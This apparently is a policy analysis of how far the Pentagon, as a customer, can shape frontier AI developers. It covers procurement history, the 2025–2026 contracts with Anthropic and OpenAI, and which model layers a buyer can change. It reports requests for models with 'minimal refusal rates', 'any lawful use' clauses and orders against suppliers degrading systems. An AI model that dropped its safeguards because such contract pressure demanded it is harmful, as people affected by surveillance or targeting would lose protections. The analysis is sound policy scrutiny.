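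CNAS recommends that governments use their purchases to encourage safe and secure AI, and suggests that procurement requirements could become industry standards. This is most plausible where businesses want the same things as governments. A bank might welcome a security test the Pentagon required, and a developer could then spread the cost over both customers. CNAS also warns that a government may use its position to demand weaker safeguards, particularly for military and police work.

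Developers already use their own models to write code for the next ones. This internal use has no outside customer to make demands, so a ministry that buys the finished product has no say in it, even though this work may affect how quickly the technology advances.

### Can the military have more influence than its spending suggests?

Revenue is an imperfect measure of influence, because the Pentagon can offer companies some things that other customers cannot, such as a security clearance. Pentagon officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. A clearance can also help a company win work from intelligence agencies.

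A slow clearance process leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers to choose from. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the most widely used frontier model in the Pentagon and the only one on its classified systems. If so, the clearance had helped make Anthropic harder to replace, which strengthened its position in negotiations.

Expected sales may matter more than current revenue. Anthropic's public sector revenue grew fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company projected that it would reach several billion dollars a year within five years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning about $68 billion a year. At that rate, public sector sales of $5 billion would be about 7% of revenue. That would make the public sector a substantial customer, but the projection covered all public bodies, not only the military, and the rest of the business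 may also grow.

Prestige is harder to value. Being trusted with classified work may help a company persuade a cautious bank that its product is secure. Anthropic has publicised being the first frontier developer on the US government's classified networks and the first to make custom models for national security customers. Consumers may react differently. Quartz, citing the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported that removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, while downloads of Claude rose 51% over the same weekend. These figures cover a few days and do not show how much revenue either company gained or lost.

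The Pentagon can also offer a developer many users, since it has roughly three million military and civilian staff. That makes it a large customer for a business software company, but consumer chatbots have far more users.

Operational data should be a stronger attraction, but a developer may never see it. The court found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Because military data is secret, the Pentagon cannot offer it in return for a developer's work unless it sets up a separate arrangement to share some of it.

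The government affects the most revenue through its influence on other customers. Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of its direct Pentagon contracts. He expected the company to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon. Some customers outside defence also hesitated. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and said the dispute had made it unwilling to commit more.

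Anthropic still regards this as a risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the court case ends. Customers might also delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. But most of this pressure came from the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it belongs under P in the bargaining condition.

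Anthropic has also given up sums comparable to military contracts for policy reasons. It says it lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If it can afford that, it may also be able to refuse a military contract of similar size.

An early customer can have more influence than a later one, because the company has fewer other customers to consider. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller, but they were buying a version of a commercial product. In the quarter when the Pentagon made its $200 million award, at least 98% of Anthropic's revenue came from outside that agreement.

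## What microchips and procurement studies show about public buyers

Frontier AI developers sold to businesses and consumers before they sold to armed forces, whereas the microchip industry started with government buyers. In 1962 the US government bought every microchip American manufacturers sold. By 1979 military and aerospace customers accounted for only about a tenth of US semiconductor sales, and the Pentagon was planning to pay for special chips because manufacturers had lost interest in its needs.

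### The first customers for the microchip

A microchip, or integrated circuit, combines several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor material. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a history of the industry published by the RAND Corporation, describes how the US armed services spent the 1950s looking for smaller and more reliable electronics. The Army, Navy and Air Force each funded different approaches, none of which led to the microchip. Jack Kilby built the first working microchip at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government money, although he knew the government was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then worked out how to manufacture microchips in quantity.

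Private customers were sceptical at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, chose not to use microchips in its new 360 series computers. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first chips were slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as separate transistors that did the same job. They were worth the price mainly in missiles and spacecraft, where size and power consumption mattered most.

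Two government programmes brought the microchip into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use microchips in the guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The Apollo computer project needed 200,000 Fairchild circuits, according to the Computer History Museum. Electronics World (1965) reported that the company that built the Minuteman II guidance system bought $16 million worth of chips in 1965. That was about a fifth of US microchip sales that year.

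The table uses Slomovic's figures to divide early US microchip sales between the federal government and all other customers:

| Year | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Sales to other customers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
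| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government figures for the first three years are estimates. Electronics World put the military share of 1964 sales lower, at about 65%, but it seems to have averaged the shares that individual companies reported, and it may not have counted NASA as military.

The price of a chip fell from $32 in 1961 to $1.25 in 1971, according to FedTech (2018). As manufacturers made more chips, they learned to waste less material and fit more circuits on each slice of silicon, which lowered their costs. Slomovic cites a type of 1970s memory chip whose price per unit of storage fell by 32% each time total production doubled. At that rate, six doublings cut the price by about 90%. Government orders paid for the early part of this process, when chips were still too expensive for most other customers.

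The government also paid suppliers as work progressed, which reduced their risk, and told them in detail how their chips performed. It wanted a second company to be able to make each chip, so knowledge spread between firms.

Military demand also influenced which material the industry used. Early transistors were made of germanium, but the armed services needed devices that worked across a wider range of temperatures, which silicon made possible. The services became a major source of demand for silicon devices, which overtook germanium ones in 1966. Military buyers therefore had some influence over the direction of the technology as well as the speed of its adoption.

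Public buyers had less success when they paid for inventions. Slomovic quotes a 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors had come directly from defence-sponsored projects. The government's main contribution was to buy a promising product early, in large quantities and at a high price.

### How the military became a minor customer

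The government lost its dominant position while its spending was still rising. Between 1962 and 1968, its microchip purchases grew from $4 million to $115 million a year, but commercial purchases grew from nothing to $197 million. In the wider semiconductor market, which includes separate transistors, the federal share of sales fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977, even though federal purchases more than doubled in dollar terms.

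Military orders were also hard to fill. Chips for weapons had to withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and pass special reliability tests. The armed services wanted manufacturers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon remained in use, but a new generation of commercial chips appeared every two or three years. The size of military orders was also hard to predict. In the bargaining condition, C (the cost of complying) was high, and M (the profit from the contract) was shrinking relative to the rest of the business. Many manufacturers chose to design for computer makers and other commercial customers instead.

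### The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme

By the end of the 1970s, the chips in American weapons were ten or more years behind commercial ones and the gap was growing, according to the Pentagon's own assessment in *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (VHSIC Program Office, 1990). The Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme in March 1980 to give weapon designers chips at least as good as commercial ones. The programme ran for ten years and cost about $918 million, against an initial estimate of roughly $200 million.

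The Pentagon measured progress mainly by the size of the smallest features on a chip, since smaller features allow more circuits in the same space. Six companies won contracts in 1981 to make chips with features of 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). In 1984 the Pentagon chose three of them, Honeywell, IBM and TRW, to reach 0.5 microns. It preferred contractors that built military electronics because it expected them to put the new chips into weapons, and it encouraged them to team up with commercial chipmakers.

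The engineering largely succeeded. All six companies delivered working 1.25-micron chips, although only IBM, which had the most modest plan, met the original schedule. IBM announced the first working chip from the 0.5-micron phase in May 1988. The programme also produced VHDL, a circuit-description language that chip designers still use.

Getting the chips into weapons proved harder. The Pentagon paid for projects to fit them into existing systems, but in April 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D bomber, was receiving them. The contractors blamed weapon programme managers, who did not want to risk delays by using expensive and unfamiliar parts. GAO (1985) had advised the Pentagon not to approve another $62.2 million in subsidies for these projects, but the Pentagon rejected the advice.

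Meanwhile, commercial firms kept improving their own chips. Intel had refused to take part in the programme. By late 1988 it was preparing to launch the 80486, a processor with more than a million transistors and features of one micron, smaller than those on the VHSIC chips then going into the F-111D. The 0.5-micron chips had even smaller features, but they were not yet in service. A weapon can take more than a decade to develop, and several generations of commercial chips may appear in that time, so a military chip that is ahead when engineers design it can be out of date when the weapon enters service.

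Security rules also caused conflict. The Pentagon restricted commercial use of the technology because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy it if companies sold it commercially. It also wanted the participants to share their results with other defence contractors. But the participants had invested about $300 million of their own money and hoped to earn it back in commercial markets, while keeping the technology from their rivals. IBM avoided the sharing rules by combining its VHSIC work with technology it already owned, which the Pentagon could not force it to share.

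The VHSIC Program Office judged the programme a success and reported that its products were spreading through military and commercial industry. But several companies outside the programme were developing similar chips with their own money, so many of the advances would probably have come anyway. The programme's clearest benefits to the military were earlier access to some technology and more experience among its contractors.

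### Commercial standards and trusted suppliers

The Pentagon later relied more openly on commercial industry. In June 1994 Secretary of Defense William Perry told the armed services to stop using detailed military specifications by default when buying equipment. Officials had to describe the performance they needed or use commercial standards, and they needed a waiver to use a military specification. This made it easier to buy current commercial parts, but the military also had to accept more of the decisions that manufacturers had made for other customers.

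Buying commercial chips created a security problem for the military, because someone in the supply chain could tamper with a chip or copy a secret design. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency arranged for IBM to make sensitive chips in a secure American factory. IBM transferred its chip business to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and the arrangement then depended on that company. The Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity now accredits trusted suppliers for separate stages, including design, manufacturing and packaging. These arrangements give the military some assurance about who handles its chips, but little influence over the wider industry's direction.

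### Where the parallel with AI fails

The early microchip is a poor guide to how much influence a military buyer has over large language models. The government bought chips when hardly anyone else would, and its orders helped lower prices to a level other buyers could afford. Commercial customers were paying for improvements to language models before the Pentagon became a significant buyer, so it never had the chance to influence the models' basic design as it had influenced the choice of silicon.

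The VHSIC programme is closer to the Pentagon's present position. In both cases a small customer has unusual requirements and depends on an industry that earns most of its money elsewhere. But the VHSIC budget was much larger relative to the industry's costs. In 1988 a first-rate memory-chip factory cost about $200 million, so the budget would have paid for more than four. Even tripled to allow for inflation, it is only about 4% of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic is committed to paying in a single year. A similar programme today could pay for specialised military AI, but not for a rival to the leading commercial models.

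One lesson from chips probably does apply to AI. The VHSIC companies could make advanced chips before the armed services were ready to use them. A ministry that pays for a special AI model will need programme managers willing to adopt it, and a way to replace it when commercial models overtake it.

### Should a buyer ask for a product or for ideas?

The history of the microchip cannot show what would have happened without government orders. Economists have tried to answer this question for other purchases by comparing firms that won public contracts with similar firms that did not.

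Concern about falling innovation among large defence contractors prompted one such study, *OPENing Up Military Innovation*, by Howell, Rathje and colleagues. It measured a firm's innovation by how often later patents cited the firm's patents. It found that in 1976 the contractors produced 15% more innovations than similar firms outside defence. By 2019 they produced between 15% and 40% fewer, depending on whether the count includes contractors' citations of their own patents.

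The full study, *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), examines US Air Force grants to small firms for research and development. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specifies what it wants, such as a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. An initial open award was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, while a conventional one was worth $150,000 and lasted nine. Winners could then apply for a second award of $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

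Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms that scored just above and just below the cutoff for winning. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the winners may have been better firms to begin with. Three evaluators independently scored each proposal's technology, team and commercial potential, and the highest-scoring proposals won, with the budget determining how many. Firms close to the cutoff should be very similar, so a sudden difference in later results between those just above and just below it is probably due to the award.

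The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant. In simplified form, the estimate is

Y = α + β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + controls

where

- Y is a later result, such as whether the firm won another military contract
- Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers
- Open is 1 for open competitions and 0 for conventional ones
- the controls include each firm's score and rank, and the competition it entered

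β₁ is the effect of winning a conventional award, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one. For later military contracts, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points (not statistically distinguishable from zero) and β₂ was 20.0. Winning an open award therefore raised a firm's chance of a later contract by 11.4 percentage points.

| Later result | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
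|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital (investment in young firms) | About +12 points | No significant effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weak evidence |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | No significant effect |
| Another grant from the same programme | No effect | Positive, weak evidence |

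The last row is the study's measure of lock-in. Officials had complained about firms that won one small research grant after another but sold little to the armed forces or anyone else. Conventional awards seem to have encouraged this, although the evidence is weaker than for the benefits of open awards. The open programme was also new, so it may not have had time to produce its own repeat winners.

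The type of competition seems to matter as well as the type of firm. Open competitions attracted younger firms, including Anduril, whose first US government contract was an open award in 2019, and may also have attracted better ones. But Howell and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they allowed for each firm's age, size and technology. Among 507 firms that had applied to the conventional programme before trying the open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, awards also led to more patents when the Air Force had been less specific about what it wanted.

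The estimate for later contracts has a wide margin of error, and a later contract did not have to involve the same technology as the original grant. The study measures whether the military bought more from a firm, which is only an indirect sign that it got something useful.

For AI, the finding is most relevant to small companies that build military products, including those that build them on another company's frontier model. A ministry often does not know what new software can do, so it may learn more by describing a problem and inviting proposals. The effect on later military contracts was also larger among firms outside aerospace and defence. These firms could adapt products they were already developing for civilian customers and show investors that the military might buy them.

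This mechanism would hardly affect a frontier developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $50,000 in revenue about every 24 seconds, and it does not need a small military grant to convince investors that it has customers. The study also offers little support for the idea that a buyer can direct a commercial technology by specifying it more closely, since the Air Force got more technology from civilian-minded firms when it gave up some control over what they proposed.

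### Government data as a source of influence

A state can also offer data that companies cannot collect themselves. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese facial recognition firms, which local police forces hire to analyse video from street cameras. A firm can use the video, or an algorithm trained on it, to improve products for other customers, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

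In theory, a government contract could either help or harm a firm's commercial work. A firm can use the same data and algorithms for the police and for shops, but if it assigns its best engineers to a police contract, it has fewer left for its commercial products. Commercial output rises only if the gain from sharing data and algorithms is larger than the loss of engineers' time.

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial recognition firms and matched them with a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They could not see how much data each firm received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras that authorities in each area had bought. They classed a police contract as data-rich if the area had more cameras per person than the median, and as data-poor otherwise.

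The method, known as triple differences, measures how firms change after their first contract and compares that change between the two kinds of contract. Both groups had won police work, so the comparison removes the effects of many benefits that any such contract might bring, such as money or a better reputation.

Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial software products than firms with data-poor ones, an increase of 20.2% on the pre-contract level. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%, so their commercial output grew even as they did more work for the state. The commercial effect grew unevenly. It was not statistically significant 18 months after the contract, but it was much clearer by the end of the third year.

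Data-rich contracts may have differed in other ways. The firms that won them were older and had more capital, and areas with more cameras might also be richer. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that these firms had been growing faster before the contract. The benefit from data-rich contracts held when they controlled for contract value, local income and the tasks involved, when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, and when they excluded firms working in their home province. To test for the effect of reputation, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won government work through another subsidiary, and again found a benefit.

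The measure of output is less certain. The economists used a neural network to classify each product as intended for commercial or government customers, and its classifications matched human labels only 72% of the time. The result held under stricter classification rules, but a count of products is an imperfect guide to their quality or commercial success.

In the bargaining condition, useful data would raise M, because a contract would be worth more to the supplier than the money it pays. A state with such data therefore has influence that does not depend on the size of its budget. The Chinese case worked because the police had a large amount of the data the firms needed and the firms could reuse what they learned from it. Military recordings from radar, sonar or drone cameras could be similarly valuable to a company that builds software to interpret them, if the ministry lets the company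 reuse the resulting algorithms elsewhere.

A developer of general-purpose models has less to gain. Its models learn from text, code, images and other material on many subjects, so one specialised dataset probably makes less difference. Secrecy also limits reuse. A model trained on classified reports could reveal them, so the military would probably keep it to itself.

Civilian data may be a better offer. Beraja and colleagues name health records and satellite data as other government data that companies want, citing a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon as an example. But a defence ministry does not usually control medical records, and a government that trades them for influence over an AI company would have to justify the trade to patients. Beraja and colleagues also warn that giving data to selected firms can discourage others from entering the market.

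### Does defence research attract private money?

A government with no special data to offer can still pay for research. This may attract private investment, an effect economists call crowding in, if companies see new opportunities or expect future orders. It may instead crowd out private research if companies let the state pay for work they would have done anyway, or if public projects compete with private ones for the same scientists.

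*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines how effective public money is, using data on industries in many developed countries and on individual firms in France. This is hard to measure because governments may support industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is, or struggling industries, which would make it look less effective.

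Moretti and colleagues therefore looked at changes in funding that were unlikely to be caused by an industry's prospects. A country's total defence research budget depends largely on politics and security. When it rises, industries that usually receive a large share of it should gain more than others. The economists used this predicted increase to estimate the effect of public funding, rather than the amount each industry actually received.

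Economists have found that when public funding of research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by roughly 5%, an effect known as crowding in. Companies in the same industry in other countries also increased their research, so a government that pays for defence research may help foreign competitors too.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Fact of the Week*, published by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a smaller estimate by the economists Pallante, Russo and Roventini. They compared US states and found that a 1% increase in military research funding raised private research by 0.11% to 0.14%, so a 10% increase would raise it by a little over 1%. The two studies use different data and methods, but both find that defence research adds to private research.

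These percentages are hard to apply to frontier AI because private spending is so much larger than public spending. Suppose the government spends $1 billion a year on research in an industry and companies spend $4 billion. If the government adds $100 million and companies respond by spending 5% more, they add $200 million. If companies were already spending $100 billion, a 5% increase would be $5 billion. It is hard to believe that $100 million of public money could attract 50 times as much from companies that already have strong commercial reasons to invest. Advanced chips and experienced AI researchers are also scarce, so extra public spending might partly just raise chip prices and salaries.

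The studies also measure the amount of research but not its subject. A company that receives money to study military AI may invest more of its own, but it can spend its own money on whatever its other customers want. The findings are likely to be more useful in areas with little commercial demand, such as AI that interprets sonar recordings. In those areas, a defence ministry can supply much of the research money, and companies have a reason to research what it wants because it is also the likely buyer.

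## What a military customer can change in a commercial AI model

A defence ministry with little say in an AI developer's research may still be able to change the product it receives. Some parts of that product are much easier to change than others. Developers first train a frontier model on a huge collection of text, code and images, which gives it most of its abilities. They then shape its behaviour, including what it refuses to do, through further training called post-training. Once the model is in service, separate programs called classifiers may screen requests and answers for forbidden uses. The model also needs servers approved to hold secret data, and many soldiers reach it through other military software. A contract sets the terms of use.

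The table shows who controls each layer in the Pentagon's dealings with American developers. The costs are rough judgements, not published prices.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the Pentagon has obtained | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | The developer | Chances to brief developers and give them test data | The most, because the developer has to train a new model or alter the one all its customers use |
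| Post-training and refusals | The developer | Special versions such as Claude Gov | Further training and safety tests for one version |
| Monitoring filters | Depends on the contract | Little from OpenAI, which says it kept full control | Little engineering, but possibly a dispute over who decides |
| Hosting | The Pentagon and cloud companies | Models on classified networks | Separate computing and months of security testing |
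| Integration | The Pentagon and its software contractors | Models inside military software, help from OpenAI's engineers | New engineering and staff training for each system |
| Contract terms | Both sides | Permission for "all lawful purposes" | Almost no engineering, but possibly lost customers and staff |

### What the companies agreed to in 2025

The Pentagon gave few details when it announced its 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. More came out after a news site sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

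Each company agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give developers data sets for testing models on military tasks, and may brief them on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The developers brief officials on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Their engineers and policy experts join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations.

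These briefings are the best evidence that the Pentagon has any influence over initial training. An official who explains a military problem early enough might affect which data a developer collects or which abilities it tests, and so change the model for every customer. But in the passages The Intercept quotes, the Pentagon only gives developers information and does not oblige them to act on it. The Pentagon also hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, but a developer could provide that by adjusting only a military version.

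The companies also gain some influence over their customer. Google agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI", and all four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting frontier AI and to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. If the Pentagon learns what AI can do mainly from these companies, it may also end up asking for what they already plan to make.

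By March 2026, the Pentagon had committed about $2 million, 1% of the announced ceiling, to its agreement with OpenAI, according to *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts. The Pentagon may also have bought OpenAI's products through other contracts.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A model that refuses questions about explosives or targeting may suit the general public, but soldiers deal with these subjects at work. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked for a version with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in P00003, an expanded version of the 2025 contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon say P00003 was a draft and the final contract has no such clause, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording.

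Some evidence points the other way. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. A government lawyer at first confirmed that the text with the refusal clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

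The Pentagon clearly made the request, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to it, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI delivered such a model. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, OpenAI said it would not provide models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. That would still allow a version that refuses somewhat less than the public one.

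A developer can train a copy of its model to answer more military questions and leave the version for other customers as it is. This costs little compared with training a new model. The reaction of employees and civilian customers may hurt the developer more than the expense does, and it belongs under L in the bargaining condition.

### Filters, servers and military software

A filter is separate from the model, so whoever runs the service can change the filter without retraining the model. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning its classifiers and other technical safeguards. Under its agreement for classified networks, the models run only in cloud data centres, not on equipment in the field. OpenAI can update the classifiers, and employees with security clearances help oversee the system. Anthropic can see less of how the military uses Claude Gov.

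Outsiders cannot check how much power OpenAI has in practice because the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the company's amended contract. The Google and xAI records released so far contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts when it published its report.

A filter might also block something the contract allows. It is unresolved which would then prevail, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* by Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

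The government has since taken a firmer position. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that national security staff depend on for their missions, or materially modify one without federal knowledge and approval. A filter update that stopped a military task could fall under this order. Agencies are to achieve this "through contractual clauses or other means", so the order's effect on OpenAI's safeguards may depend on further negotiation.

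The Pentagon has more control over where a model runs, because it decides which systems may hold secret data. In May 2026 it signed agreements to put more companies' technology on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the number of companies as eight, but the German broadcaster DW listed seven: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI.

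A model is more useful to a commander once other software connects it to military data. The Pentagon and contractors such as Palantir control much of that software. Tillipman, citing the Washington Post, writes that Claude, accessed through Palantir's Maven Smart System, generated proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to place engineers with military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations.

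The Pentagon also wants to be able to replace one model with another. In an AI strategy issued by the Department of War (2026) in January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered programme managers to insist on interfaces that other companies can use without the main contractor's help. The Air Force is trying the same approach with the software in its combat drones.

### How the contract route changes a supplier's rights

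The same model can come with different rights depending on how the Pentagon buys it. The table follows Tillipman's account of the main routes.

| Route | Where the terms come from | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard federal contract | Federal procurement rules, which let the government order changes and end the contract at its convenience | The supplier usually has to keep working and claim compensation later |
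| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the two sides negotiate, within federal law | Whatever procedure they negotiated, since the Contract Disputes Act does not apply |
| Resale through Palantir or a cloud company | The government's contract with the reseller, and the reseller's own agreement with the developer | The developer may have to rely on its agreement with the reseller |

An other transaction agreement suits a developer with enough bargaining power to write in its own limits and a right to withdraw. A developer with less bargaining power may do worse than under a standard contract, because it loses the default protections and may get little in return.

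Resale makes a developer's limits on use harder to enforce. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, but the military also used Claude through Palantir. A limit in the direct agreement might not bind someone using Palantir's Maven system unless the agreements with Palantir also contained it. Anthropic might also have to rely on Palantir to notice a breach.

OpenAI did not say which contracting route it used for its February deal on classified networks. The Intercept's documents include an amended contract of 27 February, and HigherGov lists OpenAI's original award as an other transaction agreement. If the classified work comes under that agreement, OpenAI's rights to object or withdraw are mostly those it negotiated.

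### The any-lawful-use requirement

In his January strategy, Hegseth tried to settle the terms of use for every supplier at once. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by early July 2026. This language allows the government any use the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with a model) forbids it.

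The same strategy directs the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Hegseth also ordered tests of whether models answer objectively, and told officials to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, and Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

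An order to Pentagon staff cannot force a supplier to sign, but several suppliers were willing. In February, OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes", with some added limits. In April, Google agreed to "all lawful use" of Gemini in classified settings, reportedly on more permissive terms than OpenAI's (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Altman had predicted to employees that at least one rival, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

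The General Services Administration (GSA) sought similar rights for civilian agencies. Its draft clause of March 2026 included an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", as the law firm Thompson Hine explains. The draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce data or analyses because of a supplier's policies. Companies objected, and in June GSA limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

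GSA still obtained some strong terms in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October. The clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that agencies can test a model for bias and safety and can suspend its use at any time. Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days if they make a material change that weakens a model's guardrails.

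GSA gave up its broad licence and the Pentagon did not. This may be partly because companies could criticise GSA's drafts together and in public, but each negotiated with the Pentagon separately and mostly in secret.

### Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's wording

Anthropic reportedly wanted its contract to prohibit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and to keep the power to enforce those limits. The Pentagon rejected these terms and excluded Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement protected the same two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. The company published part of the text on 28 February 2026 and announced additional wording on 2 March.

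| Subject | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's text of 28 February | OpenAI's additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | An explicit ban on mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | An explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | None |
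| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic | Mainly the Pentagon | Mainly the Pentagon |

The last row reflects Tillipman's reading, and she considers it the main difference. OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets. Anthropic's terms would have let the company decide that a use was forbidden even if government lawyers disagreed.

The March text looks stricter on surveillance, but Tillipman points out that it forbids only use that is "intentionally" for domestic surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to summarise a foreign suspect's messages, and the summary included details about Americans who wrote to him, the Pentagon could say that it had not intended to monitor them. The published text contains no definition of domestic surveillance that would settle whether the contract allows this.

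The limit on weapons depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy, so the contract might allow more if that policy required less human control. OpenAI says this cannot happen because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. However, the published text gives a date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days, so OpenAI and the Pentagon may soon have to decide which version applies.

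OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because they would have to run on the weapon and the contract covers only cloud data centres. This restriction should prevent a drone from carrying the model on board, but it does less to stop the military from using a model in a data centre to choose targets.

According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also assured the company that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that outsiders could not tell whether this assurance was binding, because OpenAI had not released the contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had told a colleague that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally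 governs covert intelligence gathering.

Civilian pressure helped bring about the March changes to OpenAI's military contract. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users had boycotted ChatGPT. Altman admitted that the deal had been "rushed". The risk of losing staff and customers gave OpenAI a reason to seek stricter wording. The Pentagon may have given up little by accepting it, since OpenAI says officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal.

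Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports a claim that Anthropic had already rejected the same compromise. If that is true, the main disagreement was over who would interpret and enforce the limits. OpenAI says it does not know why Anthropic did not reach a deal.

### Who should decide which uses are acceptable?

Tillipman argues that contracts are a poor substitute for public law on surveillance, targeting and intelligence. Legislators debate a law in public, and it lasts until they change it, whereas a contract binds only its signatories, who can rewrite it within days, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did.

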